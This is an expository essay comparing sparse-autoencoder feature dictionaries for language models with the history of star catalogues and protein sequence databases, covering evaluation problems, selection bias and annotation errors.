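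Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as it was and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. They used Gemma 2 2B for most of their tests and compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions:

- one with random directions that stayed fixed during training
- one with random encoder weights that stayed fixed
- one whose directions could move, but only as long as they kept a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points

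The last version came close to ordinary training on almost every measure. Its explained variance was 0.79 and its average label score was 0.88, compared with 0.85 and 0.90 for ordinary training. The researchers also tested whether changing features could edit one fact without disturbing others, for example placing Paris in Japan while its residents still spoke French. On this test, the restricted version did as well as the ordinary one or slightly better.

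A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This version could therefore learn a good deal, so its success is weak evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones.

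The fully fixed versions, which are a harder test, did worse. Their explained variance was about 0.6, and they scored roughly 0.6 on editing facts, compared with a little over 0.7 for ordinary training. With fixed encoder weights, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. However, the version with fixed directions matched ordinary training at picking out a given concept with one feature, at 70% accuracy in one comparison. Its encoder could still learn when each feature should fire, which helps explain the match.

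Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known features, with about 20 present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder all reached an explained variance of 0.71. One type, TopK, recovered 43% of the true features. The other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% and the others almost none. Real networks may be easier or harder than this case, but it shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well without containing most of the features that produced them. The group describes its results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

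### What a dictionary leaves out

Every dictionary also fails to reconstruct part of the activation. Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. The average squared error fell from 2.72 with the smallest dictionary to 1.14 with the largest, so 42% of the error remained after a 128-fold increase in size. The last doubling in size reduced the error by only about 6%.

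The information a dictionary fails to reconstruct affects the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on reconstructions from their dictionary of 16 million features, its predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with a tenth as much computation. No dictionary entry describes this error, which could include rare concepts, small inaccuracies in common ones, or patterns that do not fit the method.

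A dictionary can also contain features that have no label because the text used for labelling never activates them. Most of these features in Paulo and colleagues' large Gemma dictionaries did activate on text closer to the autoencoders' training data, so they were missing only from the labelled catalogue.

Other concepts seem to have no feature at all. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but they found features for only about 60% of them in their dictionary of 34 million features. They also found that a concept was likely to have its own feature only if it was common enough in the training text. They estimated that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take on the order of a billion working features.

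Dictionaries therefore favour common things, so counting entries to learn what a network represents would overstate frequent topics. A missing feature also doesn't prove that the network lacks the concept. Claude could name the remaining boroughs, perhaps by combining several more general features.

Measuring a catalogue's completeness requires an independent list of what it should contain. The London boroughs provided such a list for a small part of geography, but nobody has one for everything a language model represents. Completeness is therefore known only for subjects that someone has checked.

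### Choosing a dictionary

One response is to choose the dictionary's size by description length, the number of bits needed to write down an activation using the dictionary. Naming one feature out of 65,536 takes 16 bits, and naming one out of 1,048,576 takes 20. If the smaller dictionary uses 50 features for an activation, naming them takes 800 bits. If the larger one uses 45, its description is sparser, but naming the features takes 900 bits. The larger dictionary would need to use fewer than 40 features to take fewer bits. A full calculation also includes the features' strengths and the remaining error.

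Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed this measure in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) and tried it on images of handwritten digits. The shortest descriptions came from features for substantial pen strokes, rather than tiny fragments or memorized whole digits. This result is appealing because a person would probably choose strokes too. The measure also penalizes splitting features endlessly, which sparsity alone can reward. However, the best dictionary size depends on how much error one accepts and which inputs one wants to describe. A short description of the activations may also use different units from the ones the network computes with.

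Matryoshka autoencoders, named after nested Russian dolls, avoid choosing a single size. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues described them in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The features have a fixed order, and training minimizes the sum of several reconstruction errors,

Σ ‖h − ĥ_m‖²,

where ĥ_m uses only the first m features. In one of the dictionaries that Ghosh and colleagues trained, the values of m were 512, 1,536, 3,584, 7,680 and 16,384.

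The Matryoshka design works against absorption because the first 512 features have to describe every activation on their own. If the feature for "lion" comes later in the order, the general feature for words starting with "L" has to fire on "lion" to keep the early reconstruction accurate. Bussmann and colleagues reported less absorption but slightly worse reconstruction. Matryoshka autoencoders don't solve the other problems. In the artificial test with common and rare features, they were among the three types that recovered less than a tenth of the true features. On the edited photographs of everyday scenes, they kept improving up to a larger size than the other types but scored lower overall.

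A different response is to stop looking for one correct dictionary. Biologists, similarly, use several definitions of a species. One groups organisms that can interbreed, which works well for birds but not for bacteria that reproduce by dividing. Another groups organisms by shared ancestry. The philosopher John Dupré argues that such classifications can all pick out real differences while serving different purposes, a position he calls promiscuous realism. Leask and colleagues' practical advice is to try dictionaries of several sizes and use the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise think of features as useful ways to divide up the activations, which other features can divide further.

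This is a good defence of having features for both tourist attractions and the Golden Gate Bridge, but a weaker defence of features that change with the seed. Biologists who disagree about species are usually asking different questions, and two who apply the same definition to the same birds should mostly agree. Two autoencoders with different seeds are trained for the same purpose, on the same data and by the same rules, so any differences between their features are due to chance, and neither set is better suited to any purpose.

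A catalogue could at least label its unstable entries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built new dictionaries from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the originals, but this method requires training several autoencoders to make one dictionary. Catalogues also already miss some uncommon things, and keeping only stable features may leave out more of them, because unstable features tend to be rarer.

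## How star catalogues led to a theory of stars

Astronomers had a large catalogue of classified stars before they could explain why the classes differed. The Henry Draper Catalogue, which the Harvard College Observatory published between 1918 and 1924, gives a spectral class for 225,300 stars. A spectrum is a star's light spread out by wavelength. Dark lines cross it where atoms in the star's outer layers absorb light, and the class depends on which lines appear and how strong they are. Astronomers could explain the differences between classes by 1925.

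### Sorting the spectra

Angelo Secchi, an Italian Jesuit, sorted at least 4,000 stars by their spectra in the 1860s. Maíz Apellániz, Negueruela and Caballero (2024), in *Spectral classification*, credit him with the key idea of studying enough stars for each class to have many members. At Harvard, Williamina Fleming did most of the work on a first catalogue of 10,351 stars, published in 1890. It divided Secchi's classes into lettered ones, starting with A. As Harvard added more stars, especially very hot ones photographed from Peru, Fleming and then Annie Jump Cannon dropped some letters and reordered others. By 1901 Cannon had settled on O, B, A, F, G, K, M, the order still in use.

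The Harvard observers classified stars by the general resemblance of their spectra. Payne (1925), in *Stellar atmospheres*, quotes an early list whose compilers preferred an arbitrary grouping to being "hampered by any preconceived theoretical ideas". Astronomers with different theories could therefore use the same classes. Since the 1940s, standard stars have defined the classes, and astronomers classify a new star by comparing its spectrum with those of the standards. Maíz Apellániz and colleagues note that the star Rho Boötis has kept its class ever since, while estimates of its temperature have changed.

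A simple scheme can also lose information. Antonia Maury, another Harvard astronomer, sorted stars into 22 groups with subdivisions, including one for stars with unusually narrow lines. Most astronomers found this too complicated, according to *The Critical Importance of Russell's Diagram* (Gingerich, 2013). Only 35 of Maury's 649 stars were in the narrow-lined subdivision or close to it, but they turned out to be exceptionally luminous. The Danish astronomer Ejnar Hertzsprung complained that ignoring the difference was like classifying whales with fish.

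### A second measurement

Astronomers can classify a star's spectrum without knowing its distance, but they need the distance to work out its luminosity, the amount of light it gives off. For nearby stars, they get the distance from the parallax, a small shift in apparent position as the Earth goes round the Sun. The same star at twice the distance would have half the parallax and look a quarter as bright, so astronomers can calculate its luminosity from its parallax and apparent brightness.

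Russell's *On the Distances of Red Stars* (1910) compared parallaxes from photographs taken in Cambridge, England, with spectra classified at Harvard. A mistake in classifying a spectrum could not change the parallax, so a relation between the two was unlikely to result from either group's methods.

In 1905 Hertzsprung had used another method to compare the luminosities of stars, based on their motions. Nearby stars tend to move faster across the sky, so astronomers can use these motions to estimate the typical distance of a group of stars. He found that Maury's narrow-lined stars were more luminous than others of similar colour. In 1911 he published plots of two star clusters, the Pleiades and the Hyades. The stars in a cluster are all at about the same distance, so the ones that look brightest are the most luminous.

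By 1912 astronomers knew the distances of barely 500 stars. Russell (1912), in *Relations Between the Spectra and Other Characteristics of the Stars*, plotted spectral class against absolute magnitude, a scale of luminosity on which smaller numbers are brighter and five steps make a factor of 100. Most of the stars fell near the line

M = 0.5 + 2.2 (s − 1),

where s is 0 for class B, 1 for A, 2 for F, 3 for G, 4 for K and 5 for M. For class G the formula gives 4.9, close to the Sun's 4.7. Each step along the sequence makes a star about 7.6 times fainter. Of 218 stars in this series with reliable data, 69% were within one magnitude of the formula. A second group, the giants, were far more luminous and differed little in luminosity from class to class. The plot is now called the Hertzsprung–Russell diagram, and its main band is the main sequence.

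Someone could have drawn the Hertzsprung-Russell diagram earlier. In 1905 the Irish amateur astronomer John Ellard Gore published a table of luminosities for 42 stars, with spectral classes where he had them. Shears (2026), in *Could John Ellard Gore have pre-empted the Hertzsprung-Russell diagram?*, plotted Gore's figures and found the main sequence and a separate group of giants. There is no sign that Gore made such a plot himself, and many astronomers of the time worked only with tables.

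Two of Gore's stars lie far from the rest, in the lower left of the plot, because their spectral classes were wrong or incomplete. Russell's diagram of 1913 also had a star in the lower left, and Russell suspected the same kind of error. It was a white dwarf, a kind of very dense star that astronomers did not yet recognize. Astronomers could not tell from the plot alone which outliers were mistakes.

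It could not explain the main sequence either. Russell proposed that stars start as red giants, heat up as they contract, and then cool while moving down the main sequence. Astronomers now know that nearly all main-sequence stars fuse hydrogen in their cores, and that a star's place on the sequence depends mostly on its mass.

### Physics from the laboratory

DeVorkin (2010), in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, calls the decades from the 1860s to the 1920s the "Great Correlation Era". Astronomers found relations between spectra, brightness and motion but had no physical theory to explain them. Russell already thought temperature was the main difference between the spectral classes. But it was unclear why hotter stars should show lines from different elements than cooler ones, and many astronomers suspected that the stars were made of different things.

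Meghnad Saha, a 26-year-old lecturer in Calcutta, found the answer in 1920. When atoms get hot enough they lose electrons, or ionize, and an ionized atom absorbs different wavelengths from a neutral one. Choudhuri (2018) explains in *How the Saha Ionization Equation Was Discovered* that Saha took his equation from the chemist John Eggert, who had treated ionization as a reversible chemical reaction but could do the calculation only for hydrogen. Saha realized that laboratory experiments had already measured the energy needed to remove an electron from many other elements.

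If x is the fraction of atoms that have lost one electron, the equation is

log₁₀(x²P / (1 − x²)) = −U / (4.571 T) + 2.5 log₁₀ T − 6.5,

where P is the pressure in atmospheres, T the temperature in kelvins and U the ionization energy in calories per mole. For calcium, U is about 140,000. At 6,000 K and one atmosphere, the right-hand side is about −2.16, so x is 0.08. Saha's table gives these values for calcium at one atmosphere:

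| Temperature | Calcium atoms ionized |
|---|---|
| 6,000 K | 8% |
| 8,000 K | 46% |
| 10,000 K | 85% |
| 13,000 K | 98.5% |

A line from neutral calcium is strong in class M stars and fades out in class B. Two lines from ionized calcium are barely visible in class M, strong in class A, and absent from the hottest O stars, where calcium has lost a second electron. Saha concluded that the B stars in which the neutral line is just visible are at about 13,000 K. Similar reasoning about other lines gave temperatures for the whole sequence without assuming that the stars differed in composition.

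The catalogue alone could not have supplied the ionization energies, which came from experiments on gases on Earth. Saha also used the theory to predict that rubidium and caesium, whose lines are missing from ordinary sunlight, should produce visible lines in sunspots, which are cooler. Astronomers later found rubidium there.

Cecilia Payne, a doctoral student at Harvard, used a more rigorous version of the theory to calculate temperatures for the Harvard classes. She concluded that the classes sort stars by how ionized their atmospheres are, which depends mainly on temperature but also on pressure. At 6,000 K, lowering the pressure from one atmosphere to a ten-thousandth of that raises the ionized share of calcium from 8% to 99%. Giants have thinner atmospheres than main-sequence stars, so they reach the same class at a lower temperature. The theory predicted a difference of 10% to 20%,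 and measurements agreed.

Payne also calculated that hydrogen was about a million times as abundant in stars as silicon. Most astronomers thought stars had roughly the same composition as the Earth's crust, and Russell told Payne that the result was clearly impossible. Payne published the result but called it "almost certainly not real". *Education and Doctoral Thesis* (Wargelin, 2018) recounts that Russell accepted hydrogen's abundance four years later. DeVorkin considers the original caution reasonable by the standards of the time, partly because nobody yet knew how strongly atoms in different states absorb light.

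Many large collections of data never lead to a theory. During the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, researchers in 67 countries filled thousands of miles of microfilm with records of the weather, earthquakes, the aurora and much else. According to *Information Overload*, a Distillations magazine article on the history of big data, scientists used or even processed only a small part of it. The records came in incompatible forms, and the tools for searching them were poor. Some of the research still mattered a great deal, including the measurements of rising carbon dioxide known as the Keeling curve.

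### Allowing for what a survey misses

Russell knew that a list of bright stars is not a fair sample of stars. In his 1912 paper, he imagined a universe with only two kinds of star, one as luminous as the Sun and the other 100 times as luminous. The fainter kind is 100 times as common. The fainter stars are visible to the naked eye out to 55 light-years. The brighter ones are visible ten times as far away, so they can be seen throughout a volume 1,000 times as large.

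Suppose there are 100 faint stars and one bright star within 55 light-years. The naked-eye list then has 100 faint stars and 1,000 bright ones. The stars within 55 light-years have an average luminosity of (100 × 1 + 1 × 100) / 101, or about 2 Suns. Every star on the list beyond that distance has a luminosity of 100 Suns. Someone who trusted the list would conclude that distant stars are about 50 times as luminous as nearby ones, although the mixture is the same everywhere. This error is called Malmquist bias, after the Swedish astronomer Gunnar Malmquist, who analysed it in the 1920s.

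Astronomers can correct the bias if they know the brightness limit. They can use only the stars within 55 light-years, or weight each star by the inverse of the volume in which it would have been visible. The weighting counts each bright star as a thousandth of a faint one, which restores the ratio of 100 to 1.

The effect was large. Russell pointed out that none of the faint M stars on the main sequence is visible to the naked eye, so a naked-eye survey would suggest that all M stars are giants. The Draper Catalogue had the same bias. In Payne's table, a million cubic parsecs contain about 4.4 very hot blue stars and 7,600 stars of roughly the Sun's temperature, which is more than 1,700 times as many. The catalogue listed at most a few times as many Sun-like stars as hot blue ones.

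Modern surveys are far larger, and astronomers try to measure what they miss. The 2022 data release from the European satellite Gaia lists about 1.8 billion objects and gives parallaxes for nearly 1.5 billion. Another release was planned for December 2026. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey has collected more than five million spectra. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in June 2025, is expected to record about 17 billion stars and 20 billion galaxies over ten years.

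Astronomers calibrated the Gaia satellite's parallaxes using quasars, the very bright centres of galaxies so distant that their true parallax is practically zero. Their measured parallaxes averaged about −17 millionths of an arcsecond, which had to be an instrumental error. Without a correction, a star with a true parallax of 100 millionths would be measured at 83, so it would seem about 20% farther away than it is, and therefore about 45% more luminous.

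A selection function gives the probability that a survey includes an object with particular properties, such as brightness and position. Sloan's main galaxy survey targeted galaxies brighter than a fixed limit, but missed about 6% of those that qualified because the optical fibres that collected their light could not be placed close enough together. Researchers can account for both the brightness limit and the missed galaxies when they count galaxies. For Gaia, they estimate the selection function partly by checking which stars in a deeper survey are missing from Gaia's catalogue.

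Astronomers can also measure completeness by adding artificial stars to real images and running the usual software on them. If the software finds 800 of 1,000 artificial stars of a given brightness, completeness at that brightness is 80%, and each real star found at that brightness should count as 1.25.

### Comparing feature dictionaries with star catalogues

Labels are the closest equivalent to spectral classes, but an explainer writes a separate label for almost every feature, whereas the Harvard observers sorted their stars into a few main classes with numbered subdivisions. To plot features as Russell plotted stars, researchers would need a small number of broad classes, ideally in some order, perhaps from features that respond to single tokens to those that respond to whole topics. Standard examples of each class could keep the classes the same when researchers change explainers.

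Feature dictionaries would also need a counterpart to luminosity. A feature's firing frequency is easy to measure, but it is more like apparent brightness, which depends on the observer's distance. Firing frequency varies with the text. A feature for legal terms, for example, fires more often in court records than in recipes. Frequency also comes from the same kind of data as the label, so the two are not independent.

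A feature's causal effect on the output is a better candidate, because researchers measure it by changing the feature rather than by looking at where it fires. They would have to compare features under standard conditions, for example by raising each one by the same fraction of its usual strength, much as astronomers compare stars by calculating how bright each would look from about 32 light-years away. Another candidate is the layer or training step at which a feature appears. Crosscoders trained on snapshots of a model can already follow features over time, but the crosscoder itself affects which patterns count as the same feature.

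A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it could be used for calibration, much as Gaia uses quasars, which are so distant that their parallax is almost zero. Heap and colleagues found that label scores for random networks were often close to those for trained ones. If researchers use the score to measure what a network has learned, this is like getting almost the same parallax for quasars as for nearby stars. A plot of labels against causal effects should get the same check, because the autoencoder could produce a pattern by itself.

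The selection function for a dictionary would give the probability that a concept of a given frequency and strength has its own feature. The London boroughs missing from Claude's dictionary suggest that frequency matters a lot. Strength should matter too. In a simplified case where concepts do not overlap, leaving out a concept that is present in a share p of activations, at strength s, adds p × s² to the average error. Suppose a dictionary includes a concept only if leaving it out would add more than 0.001, and that half of all concepts have strength 1 and half have strength 3. Among concepts present in one in 100 activations, both kinds qualify, and their average strength is 2. Among those present in one in 2,000, only the stronger kind qualifies, so the average is 3. The dictionary would make rare concepts look stronger than common ones, just as a brightness limit makes distant stars look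 more luminous.

Researchers could estimate a real selection function by adding artificial concepts of known frequency and strength to a model's activations, training an autoencoder on the result, and counting how many of those concepts get a feature. Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on wholly artificial activations, so their results show that an autoencoder can miss most concepts, but not how many it misses in a particular model.

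It is harder to say what would correspond to Saha's ionization energies. It would have to be knowledge from outside the dictionary, such as a theory of how training shapes a network's weights. Interpretability researchers can experiment on a model, which gives them an advantage over astronomers, who, as Payne noted, can only observe stars.

Features, unlike stars, do not exist before anyone surveys them, which is an important limit to the comparison. Russell could combine parallaxes from England with spectra from Massachusetts because both observatories had observed the same stars. Two groups with different feature dictionaries may have no common object to measure.

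This problem is smaller for features that keep reappearing. Russell used only parallaxes that at least two observers had confirmed or that came from a single observer known to be very accurate. A first attempt at a diagram of features could similarly use only those found with several seeds, though it would then show little about rare concepts.

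## What genomics did with its sequence databases

Feature catalogues are in some ways closer to molecular biology databases than to star catalogues, because computer programs write most of the labels in both and people check very few. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (Rembeza and Engqvist, 2021) reports that one protein database, TrEMBL, had nearly 185 million entries, of which curators had reviewed 0.3% by hand. Biologists have still used such databases to reconstruct evolution and work out what genes do, and they have measured how often the labels are wrong.

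### Dayhoff's Atlas

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and its sequence is their order along the chain. Genes, which are stretches of DNA, specify these sequences. In 1965 the physical chemist Margaret Dayhoff and three colleagues published the *Atlas of Protein Sequence and Structure*, a book containing the sequences of about 70 proteins. Most were different species' versions of haemoglobin and two other proteins.

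Strasser (2012), in *Collecting Nature*, argues that collecting moved into the laboratory, whereas histories of biology usually describe how experiments displaced natural history. A museum reduces each bird to a skin and prepares all the skins in the same way so that naturalists can compare them. Dayhoff's group reduced each protein to a row of letters for the same purpose. Some of the biochemists also collected in the field. Margareta and Birger Blombäck, who studied blood clotting in Stockholm, flew to northern Sweden with a colleague for the annual reindeer hunt to get blood samples. In a talk, Strasser (2011) said that data-driven biology is new because it mixes collecting with experiment, since natural history had always depended on large amounts of data.

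Comparison also contributed to discoveries that biologists remember as experiments. Frederick Sanger sequenced ox insulin but could not tell which parts of it mattered, so he sequenced insulin from other species and looked for the parts that stayed the same. Ratti accepts much of this history in *Big Data in the Experimental Life Sciences*, a review of Strasser's later book, but asks whether the comparative and experimental traditions merged or just borrowed each other's tools.

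To compare two sequences, researchers first have to align them. For example, the short sequences MKTLVAG and MKLVAG, where each letter is an amino acid, match only in the first two positions when lined up from the left. With a gap after the K in the second sequence, they match in six. The gap represents a guess that one protein gained or lost a T during evolution.

Counting the differences between two proteins underestimates how much they have changed, because the same position can change more than once. Dayhoff and Richard Eck used all the sequences in the Atlas to estimate how often each amino acid replaces each of the others. In an earlier paper, Strasser gives the example of two versions of the protein cytochrome c that had 52 differences but, by this method, had undergone as many as 92 changes.

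Dayhoff and Eck also used the sequences to draw family trees. A computer could not try every possible tree, since there were usually several million, so their program started with three sequences, inferred a common ancestor and added one sequence at a time. They could override the program at any step. The 1966 edition included a tree that ran from yeast to humans. A year later Walter Fitch and Emanuel Margoliash published a tree with the same branches, although they had weighted the changes using the genetic code rather than a large collection of sequences. The collection therefore seems to have helped more with branch lengths than with the arrangement of the branches.

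Another discovery needed only one sequence. Eck and Dayhoff had a computer compare the protein ferredoxin with itself and found that it had evolved from a much shorter protein that doubled. Dayhoff remarked that the biochemists who published the sequence had missed this completely. They had not looked for traces of evolution in it.

### How a new protein gets its label

Biologists now sequence genes far faster than they can study them, so programs usually label a new protein by finding a similar one with a known function. The steps are roughly these:

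1. A program finds a gene in the new DNA and translates it into an amino-acid sequence.
2. A search tool such as BLAST aligns this sequence with those in a database and scores each alignment.
3. If the best match scores well enough, the program copies its label to the new protein.
4. The new entry goes into the database, where later searches can match it.

The score adds up a number for each pair of aligned amino acids, minus a penalty for gaps. In the scoring system that grew out of Dayhoff's work, the number for amino acids a and b is

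s(a, b) = log(q_ab / (p_a p_b)),

where q_ab is how often the two occupy the same position in related proteins, and p_a and p_b are how common each one is. Suppose each makes up 5% of all amino acids. Chance alone would then pair a with b, in that order, at 0.25% of positions. If related proteins have this pair at 0.5% of positions, the ratio is 2 and the pair counts in favour of a relationship.

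BLAST also estimates how many matches with a score of at least S would turn up by chance,

E = K m n e^(−λS),

where m is the length of the new sequence, n is the total length of the database, and K and λ are constants that depend on the scoring system. A very small E means that the two proteins almost certainly have a common ancestor. It does not mean that they do the same thing.

Still, common descent is a good reason to expect similar functions. Two related proteins started out identical, and natural selection tends to remove mutations that stop a useful protein from working. The main exception is gene duplication. When a cell has two copies of a gene, one can keep the old function while the other changes. De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, point out that changing a few amino acids can be enough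 to give a protein a new function. Two copies with different functions can therefore still match closely in a search.

Errors can then spread from entry to entry. If each copy preserves a correct label 95% of the time, and a wrong label never becomes right again by accident, a label has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of still being right after ten copies in a row.

### How often the labels are wrong

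*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) checked 7,255 database entries for enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. The entries were labelled as members of 37 families from six superfamilies, which are larger groups of related proteins that can carry out different reactions. Experiments had already identified the amino acids each family needs for its reaction, and the study tested whether each sequence fitted the family named in its label. In three databases with mostly automatic labels, the average error rate ranged from 5% to 63%, depending on the superfamily. In Swiss-Prot, which relies on human curators, it was close to zero for most families.

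In one study, about 85% of the errors in the sequence database examined most closely were overpredictions, meaning the label was more specific than the evidence allowed. Labels for neural network features can also be too specific. For example, one explainer labelled a feature for "Golden" as referring to the Golden Gate.

Almost none of the sequences that researchers submitted in 1993 had wrong labels, compared with about 40% of those from 2005. One bacterial protein was labelled as the enzyme mandelate racemase, although its sequence fitted a different family. Eleven close relatives had the same wrong label, probably because programs had copied it. When Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked 111 of the wrong labels, only three had been corrected. The archive keeps whatever label the submitter supplied, so nobody else can simply fix it.

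These superfamilies are especially hard to label, and the rates do not apply to whole databases. However, Rembeza and Engqvist found a similar problem in the laboratory. They took a class of 1,058 enzymes from the database BRENDA, had bacteria produce 122 of them, and tested the 65 that were soluble. They concluded from the results and the sequences that at least 78% of the class was mislabeled. Most of these proteins did not resemble the known examples. Across all of BRENDA, nearly 18% of sequences had no similarity to any studied member of their class.

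The newest figure is lower but measures something else. *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* (Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues, August 2026) reported that curators who went through ten microbial genomes made informative changes to the labels of about 13% of proteins on average, with a range from 5.3% to 22.7%. Some of these proteins had no known function before, so their old labels were incomplete rather than wrong. The curators also relied mainly on published experiments, so they would have missed many errors in the labels of proteins that nobody has studied.

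Machine learning has not removed the need for such checks. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues reviewed the labels that one machine-learning system gave to 453 poorly understood proteins of the bacterium *E. coli*, and found that existing evidence contradicted 245 of them. The system labelled one protein as an enzyme for making mycothiol, which *E. coli* does not make, and 12 as histidine kinases, although none of the 12 resembled that group. The researchers suspect that the system defaulted to labels that were common in its training data. An explainer that must label every feature could make a similar mistake.

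Most feature catalogues avoid one of these problems. The explainer labels each feature from that feature's own passages and does not copy a neighbouring feature's label, so a wrong label does not spread to other features. Explainers that learn from existing catalogues, such as SAEVerbalizer, could reintroduce copying.

### Recording how a label is known

Biologists can at least keep copied labels apart from tested ones. The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes do, attaches an evidence code to each annotation. A user can search for "Inferred from Direct Assay" and get only the proteins whose function someone has measured. Feature catalogues could use similar codes:

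| Gene Ontology code | How biologists know the function | Possible equivalent for a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from Direct Assay | An experiment measured it | Someone tested the label on new text |
| Inferred from Mutant Phenotype | Changing the gene changed the organism | Changing the feature changed the output |
| Inferred from Sequence or Structural Similarity | A curator judged it from a related gene | A person judged it from a similar feature |
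| Inferred from Electronic Annotation | A program assigned it and no curator checked | An explainer wrote the label and nobody checked |
| No biological Data available | A curator looked and found nothing | Someone looked and found no pattern |

The last code may be the most useful to borrow. By some estimates, nearly half of the features in a dictionary have no coherent pattern, but most catalogues give them labels that look like all the others.

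Evidence codes don't correct errors by themselves. Schnoes and colleagues also recommend using a more general label when the evidence supports nothing more specific, which makes the database more accurate but less informative. Human checking is slow. *Interactive tools for functional annotation of bacterial genomes* (2024) followed up 32 papers from late 2016 that reported what a protein does, and found that Swiss-Prot cited none of them by January 2024.

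### Activity and function

A label can also be wrong because people disagree about what counts as a function. In 2003, researchers began the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE), a project to map the working parts of the human genome. They recorded where cells copy DNA into RNA, where proteins that control genes attach to the DNA, and how cells package it. In *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, the ENCODE Project Consortium (2012) assigned "biochemical functions for 80% of the genome". Only a small fraction of the genome codes for proteins, and news reports took the result to mean that the rest was not junk after all.

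In *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, Graur et al. (2013) objected that the ENCODE consortium had confused activity with function. When a stretch of DNA does something useful, natural selection removes harmful mutations from it, so it changes slowly over evolution. By current estimates, less than 10% of the genome shows this sign. If 80% is functional, as the consortium claimed, at least 70% must have functions that survive without selection, which Graur et al. considered absurd.

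The dispute depends on two meanings of "function". A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but natural selection preserved hearts because they pump, so pumping is their selected effect. A causal role is any contribution that a part makes to what a larger system does, whatever the part's history. Active DNA need not have a selected effect that serves the organism. *On causal roles and selected effects* (2017) attributes roughly half of the human genome to "selfish" elements, which spread by copying themselves. Their activity helps them multiply, whether or not it helps the person who carries them.

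Some biologists thought the critics relied too much on conservation. In *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, Mattick and Dinger (2013) argued that the usual measure of conservation is circular, because it compares sequences with others that researchers assume are functionless. They added that regulatory DNA can change more freely than protein-coding DNA.

In *Reply to Brunet and Doolittle*, Kellis and Wold (2014) conceded for the consortium that separating selected effects from causal roles was useful. They still defended cataloguing both, because genetic differences in either kind of DNA may contribute to disease. Later descriptions are more careful. *Perspectives on ENCODE* (2020) counts nearly a million "candidate" control elements in the human genome and says only that they may have functional roles. The maps remained useful, but the 80% figure described how much of the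 genome was active.

A feature, too, can be active without having a function. Suppose one fires on nearly all French text and almost nothing else, but removing it from the activations doesn't change the model's output. The label "French text" correctly describes when the feature fires, but it isn't evidence that the model uses the feature to write French. The feature may only carry information left over from the input that later layers ignore.

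The feature may still be useful. Later layers may get the same information from elsewhere, much as a cell can survive the loss of a gene if another gene does the same work. The feature may also matter only on text that the researcher didn't test.

The opposite mistake is also possible. The *E. coli* protein YciO can carry out a reaction in a test tube, but over 10,000 times more slowly than the enzyme known for it. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues report that YciO does not perform this function in living cells. Similarly, an effect on the output that appears only when a researcher raises a feature far above its usual strength is weak evidence of what the feature normally does.

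Selected effects are harder to establish for features, since a researcher would have to show that training kept a feature because it improved the model's predictions. A feature could also have a causal role that never improved them, such as making the model repeat itself. Someone trying to stop the repetition would still want to find that feature, and the consortium made a similar argument about disease.

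### Data without ideas

Sydney Brenner, one of the founders of molecular biology, complained in his 2002 Nobel lecture that biologists were "drowning in a sea of data and starving for knowledge". Paul Nurse made a similar complaint in *Biology must generate ideas as well as data* (2021). He described research talks that overwhelmed the audience with data but neglected why anyone had collected them and what ideas they supported. He objected to treating large datasets as the end of the work, not to the datasets themselves.

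The dispute over junk DNA is a good example of what worried them. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology*, which uses Brenner's phrase as a heading, describes how several researchers used population genetics to estimate that humans have about 30,000 genes. Given the average protein size, most of the genome could not code for proteins. Long before ENCODE measured the genome's activity, biologists therefore had a theoretical reason to doubt that most of it was functional.

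The people who built the databases thought critics underestimated the work of collecting. Dayhoff complained that nearly every published paper had at least one typing error in its sequence. To find the errors, her group had to go back to the experimental evidence and judge whether it supported the sequence. But other scientists often saw this as clerical work. When Dayhoff applied to join the American Society of Biological Chemists, a member replied that compiling the Atlas hardly counted as her own research. Dayhoff thought collecting and interpreting sequences belonged together, because each sequence contained information about evolution that only comparison could reveal.

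Jane Richardson made a stronger case for looking without a hypothesis. In the 1970s she examined all the known protein structures by eye and sorted them by recurring shapes, which she called a new kind of natural history. Strasser quotes her argument that a program written to test one idea can test that idea objectively but misses patterns nobody expected. Her classification made the cover of *Nature* in 1977, and her way of drawing one common structure became standard.

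Richardson's work shows that careful description can reveal patterns that nobody was looking for. But Dayhoff could draw family trees from sequences because the theory of evolution already explained why proteins in different species should be similar and what their differences meant. Researchers who compare features have no equally well-tested theory of why two networks should resemble each other.

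### Whether labels can carry over between models

Biologists can transfer a label from a mouse protein to a human one because both descend from the same ancestor. Two language models that started from different random weights have no such ancestor. If they have similar features, it is probably because they learned to predict similar text. Biologists call this kind of resemblance convergence, as with the wings of birds and bats. Convergence is a reason to expect a new model to have a feature for legal language, but it doesn't give researchers a matching sequence they can use to find that feature.

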